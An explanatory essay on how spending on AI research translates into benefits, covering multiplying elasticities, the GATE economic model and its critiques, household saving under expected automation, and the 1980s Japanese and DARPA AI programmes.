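# Does directing resources into AI research bring beneficial AI sooner?

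## How spending on AI research could lead to benefits

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems that perform tasks people do by thinking, such as writing programs, reading medical scans or predicting the shape of a protein. Companies fund most of this research today, and governments and charities contribute smaller sums. Society as a whole wants the money to bring benefits such as better health, higher living standards or a lower risk of disaster. Economists have long asked how reliably research funding produces such benefits. The question is harder to answer for AI because the same research may also create serious dangers.

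Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, although that total includes data centres that serve paying customers as well as research. There are some economic arguments for investing even more in AI, with people consuming less today in order to consume much more later (delayed consumption). Yet Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to improve their systems more slowly, even though he runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. These positions are compatible because spending, progress and benefit are separate stages in a sequence of at least four.

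### The steps from money to benefit

For a dollar of AI funding to make anyone better off, the following has to happen:

1. Money buys inputs: researchers, data, and compute, which is the quantity of calculation that goes into training, testing or running AI systems.
2. The inputs yield research results, for instance a cheaper training method, or a way to detect that a system is deceiving its users.
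3. The results raise AI capability (what the systems can do, in tests or in real work), or they raise safety (how reliably the systems do what people intend without serious harm).
4. People put the new capability or the new safeguard to use.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, graph the capability side of the path from research spending to benefits. Researchers, experiments and existing AI systems together produce better algorithms. Better algorithms, combined with training compute and data, produce capability, and capability raises economic output. Later steps also feed back into earlier ones, since more capable AI helps with the research and higher output pays for more chips.

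Supply delays can hold up spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Higher prices can also reduce how much research the money buys. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices, so a laboratory whose budget rises by 10% while salaries and chips become 6% more expensive increases its research effort by only about 4%.

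Spending more on AI research may not yield proportionally more progress. A laboratory can have plenty of researchers but too little compute for their experiments, or plenty of compute but too few people with the judgement to choose good experiments. Such bottlenecks can severely limit progress. Suppose, for example, that training a system involves two processes, each using half the compute, and researchers make one so efficient that it uses almost no compute. Total compute falls by about half and overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on that process barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a burst of AI progress could die out.

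Research results can also improve the wrong sort of capability. The same economists distinguish "narrow" capability, which is useful for improving AI algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful across the economy. Progress might be fast on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as much of coding and parts of mathematics, but slow in the rest of the economy. Their model allows for this possibility but cannot show how likely it is.

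Finally, people don't always use AI for everything it can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even where AI could do a researcher's job as well and as cheaply as the researcher, people may go on doing the job because of slow adoption or regulation. Similarly, a company may have a good safeguard but leave it switched off to save money. When a safeguard does work, the benefit is preventing an accident, which is much harder to count than a new medicine.

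### How the steps multiply

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. To use invented figures, if a 10% rise in spending on AI research adds 5% to research output, the elasticity of output with respect to spending is 0.5. If each 1% of extra output then adds 0.4% to benefit, the two elasticities multiply, so the elasticity of benefit with respect to spending is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the 10% rise in spending adds 2% to benefit.

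Because the elasticities multiply, a single step with an elasticity of zero makes the elasticity of the whole chain zero. Even four steps at 0.8 each give only about 0.41. A given proportional improvement has the same effect at any step. In the invented example, raising the second elasticity from 0.4 to 0.5 does as much as raising the first from 0.5 to 0.625. Helping hospitals adopt existing systems could therefore be as good a use of effort as making research more productive, if it is equally easy to do.

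An overall elasticity below one also implies diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of an input adds less than the one before. Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.2 and annual spending of $100 billion produces a benefit of 100 units. Annual spending of $200 billion would then produce about 115 units, and $400 billion about 132. The first additional $100 billion adds about 15 units, and the next $200 billion adds about 17, or 8.5 per $100 billion.

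Extra spending on AI can be worthwhile even when the elasticity is low, because elasticities compare percentages, and a 2% increase in benefits can be worth more than a 10% increase in spending if the benefits are large enough. If the world spends $700 billion a year on AI, 10% more costs $70 billion. With an elasticity of 0.2, that money raises the benefits by 2%, which covers the cost only if AI's yearly benefits are at least $3.5 trillion. This leaves out delay and risk, which later calculations need to include. People who agree about how productive research is may therefore disagree about whether to spend more because they expect AI's benefits to be of different sizes.

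AI research should do more than pay for itself, because the money has other uses. The opportunity cost of funding it is the value of the best alternative given up. Alternatives include vaccines, schools, ordinary consumption and other AI work. For example, researchers and chips used to build a stronger model for a year can't spend that time making the present one safe.

The counterfactual effect of spending is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a company would have built a system with its own money six months later, a public grant that gets the system built today has only brought it forward by six months. Funders who credit themselves with the whole achievement overstate their effect, sometimes by a great deal.

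### Arriving earlier and moving faster

Those six months are an example of a one-time gain. Progress follows the same path as before but reaches each point earlier by the same amount. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this an "advancement" and calls a permanently faster rate of progress a "speed-up". With a speed-up of 1%, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the gain grows from one year to ten.

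People often assume that AI will produce a speed-up, in which it accelerates science and the acceleration compounds. Ord cautions that if a breakthrough that speeds up progress was bound to come eventually, whoever brings it about today has only moved its date, so the result is an advancement rather than a speed-up. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. It may well be true of a single AI company too. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei has said that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that one company's extra billions bring a given capability forward by months at most. The inference is weaker for the industry as a whole. Companies spend partly because their rivals do, so if all of them spent less, the delay could be much longer than the gap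 between them.

How much is an advancement worth? Ord imagines a curve showing how much value humanity produces in each year, with the total value of the future as the area under it. Write v₀ for the value produced per year now, v₁ for the value per year at the very end of humanity's future, and δ for the number of years by which everything moves forward. If the end comes on a fixed date (the sun burns out, say), the change in total value is approximately

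(v₁ − v₀) × δ.

If progress is advanced by δ years, humanity skips δ years at today's level of value, v₀, and gains δ years at the final level. If today's level is 100 units a year and the final level is 300, advancing progress by one year adds 200 units. But progress may also bring humanity's end closer, for example by leading sooner to a technology that destroys civilisation. If the end also comes a year sooner, there are no extra years at the final level, and the total changes by −v₀ × δ, a loss of 100 units, even though everything good still arrives a year earlier.

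In a shorter essay, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord concludes that even solid historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot settle whether faster progress is good. That depends on how humanity ends, which he does not claim to know. His calculations also give no extra weight to benefits that arrive early, though timing matters a great deal to someone who is ill now. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

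*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could reduce other threats, including those from engineered organisms. On that paper's reasoning, delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk to humanity if AI is a large part of it, and to raise the total if the other threats are larger. Deciding which case applies means comparing the two risks, and nobody can measure either at all well.

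### Differential progress

An advancement moves everything forward together, but funders rarely face that choice because they pay for particular projects. Differential progress means advancing some kinds of technology, such as safety, faster than others. Nielsen (2024) traces the original term, "differential technological development", to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In energy, for example, governments have pushed low-emission technologies ahead of the alternatives because they reduce a danger that other technologies cause. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* proposes extending this approach to risks beyond climate change, by delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward defences and safer substitutes.

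One objection is that trying to steer technology is futile, because people will eventually develop any technology that is feasible. This has some force against trying to prevent a technology forever, but much less against changing the order in which technologies arrive. The order matters because a safeguard is worth more if it exists a year before the danger than a year after. A more practical difficulty is knowing which technologies to speed up and which to delay. *Differential technological development some early thinking*, an early funder's look at the subject, started from a general presumption that technological development is good and from low confidence in anyone's ability to plan around such considerations. Ord adds that if advancing everything together would be harmful and advancing certain parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is worse than it first appeared.

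Anthropic recently said that it had moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to security and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company gives up whatever those people would have added to its next model. The number of people moved doesn't measure how much their work will improve safety. Their work may also serve commercial ends, since a system that follows instructions more reliably is a better product.

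### Four questions that people run together

People arguing over AI funding tend to shift between four questions: whether spending makes AI more capable, whether it makes AI safer, whether more capable AI benefits people, and whether it is better for AI to arrive sooner. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a supporter may cite rising test scores as proof that investment works, while an opponent may accept those scores and want less investment because of them.

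Evidence on whether money buys AI capability comes from two state programmes of the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the American military research agency. More comes from the much larger sums that companies have since spent on training AI models, and from what is known about research effort inside those companies. The evidence on safety includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's judgements of a system's answers, which both improved safety and sped up products. It also includes OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research and Anthropic's attempt to automate such research. The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much society should be willing to pay for AI safety.

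Protein structures, medicines and software show how far AI capability turns into benefit when systems are used outside the laboratory. GATE, an economic model of AI investment and automation, covers nearly the whole chain from investment to benefit. It also compares consumption today with consumption later, so it bears on the value of getting the benefits early as well as on what investment can buy. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch a superintelligence weighs the lives that would be lost through delay against the risk of launching too soon.

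## The GATE model and the case for consuming less now to invest in AI

A society delays consumption by making fewer cars and restaurant meals this year and more machines, power stations and laboratories. The usual case for doing this is that the extra equipment raises output year after year. If AI systems will one day do most of the work that people do now, output could become many times larger, and investing more now might also bring that increase forward. This would be an advancement in Ord's sense. If the increase is large enough, even a severe sacrifice might be worthwhile if it moved the date only slightly.

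The fullest statement of this argument is GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a simulation of the world economy that the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025 (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). In the model, a planner who knows how AI will develop decides each year how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner's goal is to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. The simulation therefore shows how much AI investment would be worthwhile if the equations were right, which may differ a lot from how much companies will actually invest.

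### From investment to automated work

The GATE model first converts money into compute. A dollar of hardware performs H arithmetic operations (FLOP) a year, where H was about 10¹⁸ at the start of 2025. Algorithmic efficiency, S, starts at 1 and rises as algorithms improve, reaching 2 when the same result takes half the compute. "Effective compute" is compute multiplied by S, so its price is 1 ÷ (H × S).

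Research spending improves both H and S. For software the equation is

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ ÷ S^φ

where I is yearly spending on software research, λ (0.14 by default) is how strongly progress responds to spending, φ (0.32) is how quickly the easy ideas run out, and θ is a constant that makes S grow by 70% a year at the start. These values imply steep diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget from its starting level of $5 billion multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or about 1.10, so S grows by 77% a year instead of 70%. Meanwhile each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about a fifth. Hardware improves according to an equation of the same form, and both H and S have ceilings.

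The total stock of effective compute, C, then changes each year by

C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + N × H × S

where N is the number of dollars' worth of new chips. The first term is there because a better algorithm improves every chip already running. The second writes off 30% of the hardware each year. The third adds the new chips, which are the only ones to benefit from better hardware design.

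The planner has to pay more than N for those chips, because factories take years to build and hurrying them is expensive. With the default settings, if new chips add a fraction x to the existing stock within a year, each dollar's worth costs on average

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x dollars.

Adding a tenth to the stock costs $1.34 per dollar's worth, and doubling the stock costs $10.

Compute then has to turn into automation. The authors line up all the tasks in the economy by difficulty and suppose that the fraction AI can do, f, depends on R, the effective compute of the largest training run so far:

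f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(R ÷ R₀) ÷ log(R₁ ÷ R₀)

AI begins to take on new tasks at R₀, about 10^30.6 FLOP, and can do every task at R₁, 10^36.5 FLOP. The fraction of tasks AI can do stays at 10% below R₀, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in R until R₁. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although letting a system compute for longer on each answer can partly make up for less training. The value of R₁ is little better than a guess. It comes from an older estimate based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the paper gives a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

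Compute that the planner doesn't use for training runs "digital workers", copies of the AI that do the automated tasks alongside people. Output, Y, is

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant standing for all other technology, and W is the combined work of people and AI:

W = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65.

Here xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i. A negative ρ makes the tasks complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on half of all tasks while capital stays fixed. If the workers it displaces remain idle, output only doubles. If they all move to the other half of the tasks, which is GATE's default assumption, output roughly triples.

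Finally, the planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment so as to maximise the sum over all future years of

e^(−(β − g)t) × U(c), where U(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η).

In this formula, c is consumption per person in year t, g is population growth (0.25% a year), and β is the rate at which consumption loses value just because it comes later (5% a year). The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When η is 1, U becomes the logarithm of c, and a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one.

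Higher output leaves more to invest, which raises output further. In GATE, the earnings from automation pay for more chip factories. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought GATE represented this loop better than earlier models had.

### What the planner chooses

The planner starts spending enormous sums immediately, years before AI produces much. In the default run at launch, AI development took 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, listed this result among the model's unrealistic predictions. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), by Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop the model, put the best level of AI investment in 2025 even higher, at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. By comparison, the four big American technology companies plan to spend well under 1% of world output in 2026.

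Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by pointing to the world's wages. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI if it could do every job, so very large upfront spending could be economically justified. This explains why an investor might be interested, but it is a poor measure of the benefit to society. If a machine does a driver's job for the driver's old wage, its owner gains what the driver loses. Society gains only to the extent that the machine makes the work cheaper or lets people produce more. In GATE, most of the gain comes from the economy growing much larger.

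The GATE model includes add-ons intended to make this result less extreme. One has investors count only a tenth of the returns to AI research, to represent benefits that go to competitors and customers. It hardly changes the initial investment, presumably because it applies only to research and much of the money goes on chips and data centres. Another has investors expect a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both switched on, investment falls to about 15% of output, which is still around $16 trillion.

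In GATE's default run, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with a recent average of about 3%. Even with both complications and the assumption that no displaced worker ever changes jobs, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The default forecast for 2027 is 23%, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". Actual growth in 2027 won't be a clean test of GATE, however, because the forecast assumes that the world began investing on the planner's scale in 2025. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes such numbers as conditional on the assumptions and much less reliable than the general pattern, and warns that the program that searches for the planner's best choices sometimes gets them wrong.

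Real investors put less into AI than GATE's planner does. An outside reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published points out that investors in complete and competitive markets would make the planner's choices, except where research benefits people who don't pay for it. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may follow the crowd. They also concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, though it could equally be evidence against the model, and they say they cannot identify its main cause.

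### A break-even calculation

A simpler example shows what drives these results. Suppose consumption per person is 1 unit a year for the next 20 years and then rises tenfold permanently. If people give up 24% of their consumption for the first ten years, the rise comes δ years sooner. Utility is logarithmic, so a year at consumption c is worth ln c.

1. Consuming 0.76 units instead of 1 costs −ln 0.76 = 0.274 a year, or 2.74 over ten years.
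2. Each year at 10 units instead of 1 adds ln 10 = 2.30.
3. The sacrifice breaks even when 2.30 × δ = 2.74, so δ is about 1.2 years.

A discount rate of 3% a year makes the bargain worse, because the sacrifice comes first. The ten years now cost 0.274 × 8.64 = 2.37, where 8.64 is the discounted sum of ten years. The gain from having the rise δ years early is

2.30 × e^(−0.6) × (e^(0.03δ) − 1) ÷ 0.03,

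in which e^(−0.6) discounts it over 20 years. Setting this equal to 2.37 gives δ of about 1.8 years.

Other assumptions move the answer further:

| Version of the example | Years sooner needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, no discounting | 1.2 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 1.8 |
| Discount rate of 5%, as in GATE | 2.4 |
| Discount rate of 5% and η of 1.45, as in GATE | 3.9 |
| No discounting, sacrifice of 24% of output | 1.7 |
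| No discounting, threefold rise | 2.5 |

The fifth row matters because GATE's 24% is a share of output. The world already saves about 27% of its output, so people consume about 73%, and taking another 24% of output from them would cut their consumption by a third. The planner could take some of the money from other investment instead, but then the world would build fewer houses, roads and ordinary factories, and people would be worse off later.

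The size of the rise matters even more. Potlogea and Ho contrast their results with those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. If the whole rise in the example were 2%, the same sacrifice would have to bring it forward by almost 140 years to be worthwhile. Someone who shares Acemoglu's expectations can therefore reject the argument without taking a view on how productive AI research is.

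For someone who does expect a tenfold rise, the case for investing depends on how much sooner the money brings it. If the rise comes six months sooner, the undiscounted gain is 1.15 and the loss is 2.74, so people end up worse off. Bringing the rise forward by six months would justify giving up at most 11% of consumption for ten years.

GATE's software equation gives one estimate of how much sooner AI advances would arrive with more funding. With a constant yearly budget I, the time needed to reach any given level of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to I^(−λ), where λ is 0.14. Doubling the budget multiplies that time by 2^(−0.14), or 0.91, so a level due in 20 years arrives about 1.8 years sooner. At a 3% discount rate, that would just make up for sacrificing a quarter of world consumption, and doubling a $5 billion budget costs almost nothing by comparison. If only better algorithms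 mattered, the world could have most of the benefit without the sacrifice.

The rest of the money has to be spent on chips, which wear out. At GATE's rate of wear, less than a tenth of the chips bought in year 10 would still be working in year 19. The lasting products of early spending are better algorithms, better chip designs and trained models, so in this example it is better to pay for research early and buy most of the hardware close to the date.

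Even the research estimate rests on thin evidence. GATE obtains λ by multiplying a figure of 0.4 for researchers' labour, based mainly on the development of the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35 to allow for the difference between spending money and adding labour. Doubling the budget would bring a 20-year goal forward by about eight months if λ were 0.05, and by more than three years if it were 0.25. The case for giving up a quarter of consumption therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well for AI.

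### Objections to the model

GATE already accounts, at least roughly, for critics' frequent objection that chip factories and power supplies cannot expand fast enough. Suppose that replacing all the world's AI chips would cost $1 trillion at ordinary prices, and the planner spends $25 trillion on new ones in a single year. By GATE's cost formula, the planner gets only about $1.4 trillion worth of chips, and the other $23.6 trillion is the added cost of buying so quickly. The planner accepts this cost because the expected benefits of AI are so large. A government that doubted those benefits, or suspected that an engineering problem would delay progress anyway, would do better to buy the chips more gradually.

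Slow adoption is a more serious omission. In GATE, AI takes over a task as soon as it is able to and the planner finds it worthwhile, with no delay for regulation or for employers to reorganise the work. If such delays determine when people get the benefits, extra spending on chips and research may not bring those benefits any sooner.

Robotics is the most obvious case. In GATE, digital workers with enough compute can do every task, including laying bricks and washing patients, without anyone having to build robots. Suppose instead that half of all tasks need hands and that robots never become good enough to do them. Unlimited AI on the other half then roughly triples output if displaced workers can move to the physical tasks, and doubles it if they can't. If consumption rises in proportion, the undiscounted break-even in the example goes from 1.2 years to 2.4 if workers can move and 4.0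 if they can't, which weakens the argument for investment but doesn't overturn it.

The reviewer's main technical objection concerns ρ, which sets how well work on one task can replace work on another and which GATE holds constant for decades. An AI that at first does routine work for an experienced lawyer, making her time more valuable, may later supervise or replace her. The reviewer thinks many of GATE's general predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy. Potlogea and Ho report that growth is usually still very fast with much stronger bottlenecks. That answers the worry that they chose the wrong constant value for ρ, but not the objection that ρ may change as AI improves.

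Market power could raise or lower investment. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that a company with no serious rivals might restrict its supply of AI to keep the price high, so that output grows less than GATE predicts. Before that stage, companies racing to become the monopolist may spend too much, which the reviewer observes works like a subsidy to research in winner-take-all markets. An add-on that can only reduce the apparent returns to research doesn't account for this possible overspending.

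The planner's formula counts only consumption, so a death in an AI-related accident would matter only through the consumption lost, and GATE doesn't model such accidents. The reviewer lists loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability as harms that the companies doing the research don't bear, and concludes that slowing development may be good for society even though research also has benefits that companies cannot capture. Potlogea and Ho accept that these harms have to be weighed against the case for more investment, but they don't attempt to do so. Until someone does, GATE's result is at most an estimate of what would be worth spending on an AI that was already safe. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch a superintelligence develops this qualification much further.

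In GATE, a single representative household makes the sacrifice and enjoys the reward. In reality, these may be different people. Someone aged 75 would give up consumption for ten years and probably not live to see year 20. The reward may also go to only a few people. Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit and give up 24% of it for ten years. Total consumption then rises from 10 to 100, but one person owns the AI and gets 91 units while the others stay at 1. The average gain in utility is (ln 91) ÷ 10 = 0.45 a year, instead of 2.30 if everyone shared equally, and the break-even time rises from 1.2 years to about 6. Taxing the owner and paying everyone a dividend would shorten it, but the people making the sacrifice would have to trust a future government to do this 20 years after they started.

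GATE has also been criticized for two omissions that make its growth forecasts too low. It holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI never speeds up medicine or materials science, and it doesn't allow self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI improves AI quickly without more chips or money from outside. Potlogea and Ho treat the criticisms in both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, and they think it's a mistake to be almost certain either way about growth above 30% a year. That is sensible about growth, but it doesn't settle whether people should consume less now to invest in AI. If AI could improve itself without much more money, growth might rise more and sooner, but giving up consumption would do less to hasten it.

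### Saving to own the machines

People who expect AI to take over most work have another reason to save. They may want to own some of it before it arrives, so that they still have an income when their own labour is worth little. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this motive on its own. AI arrives on an uncertain date, replaces all human labour at once, and raises productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 30%. The total amount of labour stays the same, but a household's share of the income from it now depends on how much capital it owned when AI arrived:

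share of household i = (kᵢ ÷ K)^γ ÷ average of (kⱼ ÷ K)^γ over all households

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average, and γ is how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At γ = 0, every household gets the same share. At γ = 1, Maresca's main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at γ = 2 it gets 21% more.

An extra unit of capital therefore earns its normal return plus a "strategic premium", whose value to the household is

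p × (γ ÷ k) × (discounted value of all future AI wages)

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, k is the household's capital, and the last term counts each year's wages according to how much the household would then value extra consumption. The premium exists even if capital earns very little in production, because owning more of it improves the household's place in the queue.

Using two published sets of forecasts for AI's arrival, Maresca finds one-year interest rates of about 10% and 16% at γ = 1, compared with about 3% at γ = 0. Households initially save around 80% of output. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because Maresca calls these savings rates extreme and expects real people, who have debts and differing beliefs, to react much less.

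The results at γ = 0 are a bigger problem for the argument for delaying consumption. Households then expect the same explosive growth but have no shares to compete for. Because they expect to be far richer later, it makes sense for them to consume more now, so they save less than usual and even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. GATE's planner expects similar wealth but consumes less now, largely because investment in GATE makes the growth come sooner, whereas in Maresca's model its date is fixed whatever people do.

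Maresca describes the competition at γ = 1 as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but since they all do so, nobody's share changes and everyone consumes less. But if the savings pay for data centres and chip factories, AI arrives sooner and everyone gains from that, so the race may push people towards the investment that GATE's planner would want. Maresca acknowledges that private research spending probably affects the arrival date, and says he fixed it to keep the model tractable.

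The reply is right that such saving need not be wasted, but how much it helps depends on where the money goes. Someone who buys land or existing company shares to be rich when AI arrives has not built anything, although the seller may use the money to do so. Nothing limits the race to the amount of saving the planner would choose, because each household counts a bigger share as a gain even when it comes entirely at its neighbours' expense. If people raised their saving from 27% of output to Maresca's 80% for ten years, their consumption would fall from 73% of output to 20%. In the undiscounted example, the tenfold rise would then have to come 5.6 years sooner to make up for the lost consumption.

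## Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

GATE's equation for software research assumes that researchers already have methods worth improving. In the 1980s the Japanese and American governments each paid for about ten years of research on machine intelligence when nobody knew how to build it. Their programmes are therefore a test of what funding can achieve before a workable method exists.

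Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and its staff at around 100 young engineers. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, gives the initiative's official cost as just over $1 billion.

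### Japan's bet on logic

MITI had some reason for confidence. In the 1970s it had funded and coordinated most of a project on integrated circuits that helped Japanese companies dominate the market for memory chips, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). But memory chips already worked, and the companies only had to improve them. In the Fifth Generation project, MITI wanted a kind of computer that nobody had built, partly to answer the criticism that Japan copied American technology.

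After three years of study and more than a hundred meetings, the planners settled on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas most programming languages require the programmer to tell the computer what to do step by step. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Cara's grandparent. The planners thought that an intelligent machine would mostly make inferences of this kind, and that many processors could make them at once. Their target, according to Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, was a prototype with 1,000 processors making between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

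The engineers began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and found that it was badly suited to parallel work. A Prolog program searching a maze tries one turning and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries the next. This backtracking is difficult to keep track of when many processors work on the same problem. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, therefore switched to a language called KL1, based on work by one of its researchers, Kazunori Ueda. Each rule in KL1 has a condition called a guard, and the computer uses the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the alternatives. This made parallel programs practical, but it gave up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning, so programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves.

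By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, along with an operating system, a theorem-proving program and experimental systems for legal reasoning and genetic data. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reports that programs ran from several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Figures that Kahaner reproduces seem to imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so 1,000 processors would perform 200 million a second if none had to wait for another. That rough calculation puts the hardware within the target range.

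Hardly anyone outside the project wanted to buy ICOT's hardware. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) attributes the failure of MITI's strategy to Japanese companies' refusal to turn the hardware into products. The companies had good reason to refuse, because ICOT measured its speed-ups against one of its own processors, whereas a customer would have compared the machine with an ordinary computer at the same price, and ordinary computers were improving very quickly. The speed of ICOT's single processors quadrupled every three years. If commercial processors improved at that rate, a special design that started out ten times faster would lose its lead in five years. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, acknowledges that one could call it naive to try to leapfrog the new commercial microprocessors.

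Large KL1 programs also needed ICOT's special hardware, because the version of the language for ordinary UNIX computers was too limited to run them. ICOT needed a two-year follow-on project to make the software usable on other computers.

Even a cheap, fast inference machine would not have solved the harder problem of supplying the knowledge, because people would still have had to write the rules and get them right. Yuji Yamadori, a director at the organisation that had planned the project for MITI, reported a worry that rule-based AI would not spread further in Japanese companies because techniques for developing it were not yet established.

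### DARPA's pyramid

Alarm in the US Congress about the Japanese project helped DARPA get money for its own programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the work as a pyramid. Facilities for researchers were at the bottom, followed by chips, computer architectures (how processors and memory fit together) and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. DARPA would advance all the layers at the same time and connect them.

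Kahn thought research was too unpredictable for him to promise particular products. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress wouldn't fund the research without such promises, so he built the proposal around three military applications with target dates. Cooper also insisted that work on the applications begin at about the same time as the research they depended on, so engineers started designing systems around computers and programs that did not exist yet.

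Much of the plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A simple rule might be that a pilot should check a valve if the fuel pressure falls. DARPA hoped to produce an expert system that engineers could adapt to many jobs.

### Three applications

DARPA wanted the autonomous land vehicle to scout a battlefield, driving more than 30 miles at speeds of up to almost 40 miles (64 km) an hour. According to the Good Science Project, a non-profit group concerned with how science is funded, this required a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when standard machines managed 30 to 40 million. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for a kilometre at walking pace. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reports that in 1987 and 1988 it drove across open country at up to 5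 km an hour and completed about 75% of its test runs.

The vehicle needed more than faster computers to meet its goals. Its vision software looked for the edges of the road, and a shadow or a change in the light could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next. The engineers had hoped for a single method for most conditions, but they seemed to need a separate algorithm for each. Meanwhile, the contractor, Martin Marietta, had to prepare for one public demonstration after another. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but could not get the vehicle around a parking lot. DARPA intended the vehicle for the Army, which had not asked for one, and cancelled it in 1988.

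The Pilot's Associate was to act as an extra crew member in a fighter aircraft, combining five expert systems for jobs such as planning the mission and choosing tactics. In a simulation in March 1988 it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but its developers expected faster computers to solve that within a few years. Combining the expert systems was a bigger problem, because each had its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice. The Lockheed team partly solved this by giving all five a shared description of the pilot's plans and goals. But nobody had a general method for geometric reasoning, which the system needed to recognise another aircraft's manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the Associate would not be ready for real aircraft.

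Battle management, which helped naval commanders plan operations, was much more successful. The developers installed a test system near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. By 1987, some tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes with the system. Expert systems suited this work because experienced officers could explain many of the rules they followed, and the computer didn't have to interpret camera images. The Navy also wanted the system, so a working program would have users.

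The land vehicle, the best-known failure of the three, is a poor measure of what happened to the programme's billion dollars. Its first phase cost a little over $13 million, and DARPA's two main contracts for the Pilot's Associate came to $22 million. Together these were about 3.5% of the budget, although DARPA spent more on related research into vision and speech.

### Parts that needed one another

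Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". They suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail, which is acceptable for an agency that makes many separate bets but a serious problem when the bets have to succeed together. If a system needs three new components and each has a 15% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.15³, or about 0.3%.

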